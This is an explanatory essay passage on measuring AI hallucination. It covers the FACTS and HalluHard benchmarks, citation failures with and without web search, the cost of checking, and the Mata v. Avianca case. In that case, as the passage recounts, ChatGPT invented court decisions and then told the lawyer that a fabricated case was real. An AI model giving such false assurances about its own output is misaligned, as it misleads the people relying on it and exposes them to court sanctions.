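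An updated version is now one of four parts of the FACTS suite by Cheng and colleagues. The suite has 3,513 examples, some of which the data science platform Kaggle keeps private (InfoQ, 2026). In the December 2025 results, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score and scored 69.0% (±2.1 points) on the grounding part. About three in ten of its answers failed, even though the model was given the document. Some of those may have failed because they didn't properly address the request rather than because they contained a hallucination.

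The same model scored 46.1% on the suite's questions about images. These questions, like the one about the locomotive, often require outside knowledge, so we cannot conclude from this score that models are less faithful to images than to documents.

Google wrote this benchmark, and a Google model came first. In *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Hacks/Hackers credits the researchers with documenting their method and keeping some questions private, but wants researchers without ties to an AI company to replicate the results. Google has since released newer models, so the 69% figure applies only to late 2025.

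### Finding sources as well as reporting them

Search works very well for short questions about documented facts. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 answered only about half of SimpleQA correctly from memory, but that its reasoning version can reach 95.1% with web search. The paper's own benchmark instead requires long answers on specialist subjects, with a citation for each factual claim.

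HalluHard has 950 starting questions, of which 250 are about law, 250 about research papers, 250 about medical guidelines and 200 about programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30. Another language model writes a follow-up question after each of the tested model's first two answers, so every conversation has three turns.

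For law, research and medicine, a program extracts claims together with their citations and samples five from each answer. It searches the web for the sources, opens pages and PDFs where it needs the full text, and selects the most relevant passages. A language model then judges whether the reference is real and correctly described, and whether its content supports the claim. If either judgement is negative, the claim counts as a hallucination:

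H = hallucinated claims / extracted claims that the judge can verify

A true claim that cites the wrong paper is an error, and a claim with no citation isn't counted. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge assesses each answer as a whole and fails it if the code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

Fan and colleagues tested many models answering from memory but only two with web search, because the judge couldn't open the links that Gemini's search returned and the open models had no built-in search. The table shows those two models with and without web search. For programming, the figures are shares of answers rather than of claims.

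| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search → search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search → search |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

Search clearly lowered both models' average hallucination rates, halving Claude's and cutting GPT-5.2's by almost 16 points. The two small increases, for Claude on programming and GPT-5.2 on law, could easily be due to chance. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* describes both models as hallucinating about 30% of the time with search, which is right for Claude but too low for GPT-5.2.

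It's less clear why search didn't help GPT-5.2 on law. More reasoning lowered its rate there, though not steadily. Without search, the rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% at the default setting and 25.7% with the most. Claude's rate on the same questions barely changed with its reasoning setting.

### Real papers, wrong contents

On research questions, search cut the share of claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share of claims that the cited source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. When the models failed with search, they usually cited a real paper for something it doesn't contain.

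Fan and colleagues illustrate this with an answer that claimed SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The answer cited the right paper with the right details, but that paper stresses that the reference answers should not change over time. Anyone who only looked up the title would have missed the error.

One likely cause is that models couldn't open PDF files from the links they retrieved, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. A model may then have only a title and a short extract, and has to guess the rest or leave it out. Claude also cited encyclopedias much more often than GPT-5.2, which more often retrieved research papers, so some of Claude's advantage may come from choosing sources that are easier to read. That is a sensible way to avoid errors, but an encyclopedia article may lack the detail a specialist wants.

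Errors could also persist through a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers appeared again in later ones, and hallucination rates on the subjects with citations tended to rise from turn to turn. A user may find an incorrect reference more convincing each time it reappears.

In a separate experiment with short questions, Fan and colleagues compared invented artworks and papers with real but obscure ones. Models often declined to answer about the invented items but tended to guess about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure subject leaves a few traces in the training text, so a guess has some chance of being right. The schoolteacher is probably an obscure subject of this kind. Search would help with a little-known painter whose gallery has a website, but it can't retrieve a record of the teacher's career in the 1980s if nobody put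 one online.

### Court decisions that anyone could look up

Invented court decisions have reached courts in several countries, even though they should be among the easiest fabrications to catch. A legal citation names the parties and usually gives the volume and page where the decision appears, and lawyers can search databases for it.

In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger was suing the airline over an injury, and in early 2023 his lawyers filed a brief that relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers replied that they couldn't find most of them. The court couldn't find them either and ordered the passenger's lawyers to produce copies. They filed text that ChatGPT had generated. In June 2023 the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

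The lawyer who had used ChatGPT made some attempt to check. He testified that he had looked for the full text of one decision and failed to find it, but hadn't believed that ChatGPT could invent a case. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and its answer was yes. He trusted that answer, although the failed search was much better evidence.

The other side exposed the fabrication. The judge's ruling listed the harms of fake opinions, including the time and money an opponent has to spend showing that they are fake.

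A real decision that doesn't support the lawyer's argument is harder to catch than an invented one, because a database will confirm that it exists and somebody then has to read it and understand how it applies. HalluHard's legal figures combine invented decisions with real ones that don't support the argument, so they don't show how many of the failures a quick search would have revealed. Its questions come largely from bar exams and existing tests of legal AI, and its rates are for single claims, so they don't estimate how often court filings contain fabrications.

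### What it costs to check

To test their automatic judge, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check the claims in ten answers to research questions. Checking the claims, a little over 120 in all, took about 10 hours because the students had to understand each paper before they could judge what it supported. At about an hour per answer, or five minutes per claim, few of the users who say they always verify what a chatbot tells them can be checking this thoroughly.

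Most people would check a few claims and hope that the rest are similar. If a share p of the claims fail, and failures are independent of each other, the chance of finding at least one among n checked claims is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For Claude's research answers with search, p is 29.6% if the user reads the sources closely enough to catch every failure. Checking three claims then gives a 65% chance of finding at least one failure. If the user only confirms that the sources exist and match their descriptions, p is 7.0% and the chance falls to 20%. People are most likely to make this quicker check, which misses most failures.

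Software can do some of this work cheaply. The web searches needed to judge ten answers cost about $0.11, excluding the cost of running the language model. The judge agreed with the students' consensus on 97.0% of verdicts about references and 87.9% of verdicts about content. SAFE, which uses only short extracts from search results, agreed on 94.0% and 81.8%. Because there were so few claims, the gap on content is only about seven verdicts. That is weak evidence that reading full texts helps, although it would be surprising if it didn't.

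The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content verdicts, so part of the remaining disagreement comes from claims that are hard to judge. Still, an error rate of about 12% is large compared with a measured hallucination rate of 30%. A developer could use such a program to flag doubtful citations for a person to read, but a lawyer couldn't safely file citations just because the program passed them.

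No program of this kind can detect that the reporter confused two teachers, because the article does support the claim. Detecting that error requires a second source, such as a staff register or a former colleague, and finding one may take far more than five minutes. If the 1986 article survives only on microfilm in the town's library, the claim about Kenya is still checkable, but hardly any chatbot user will spend an afternoon there to check it.
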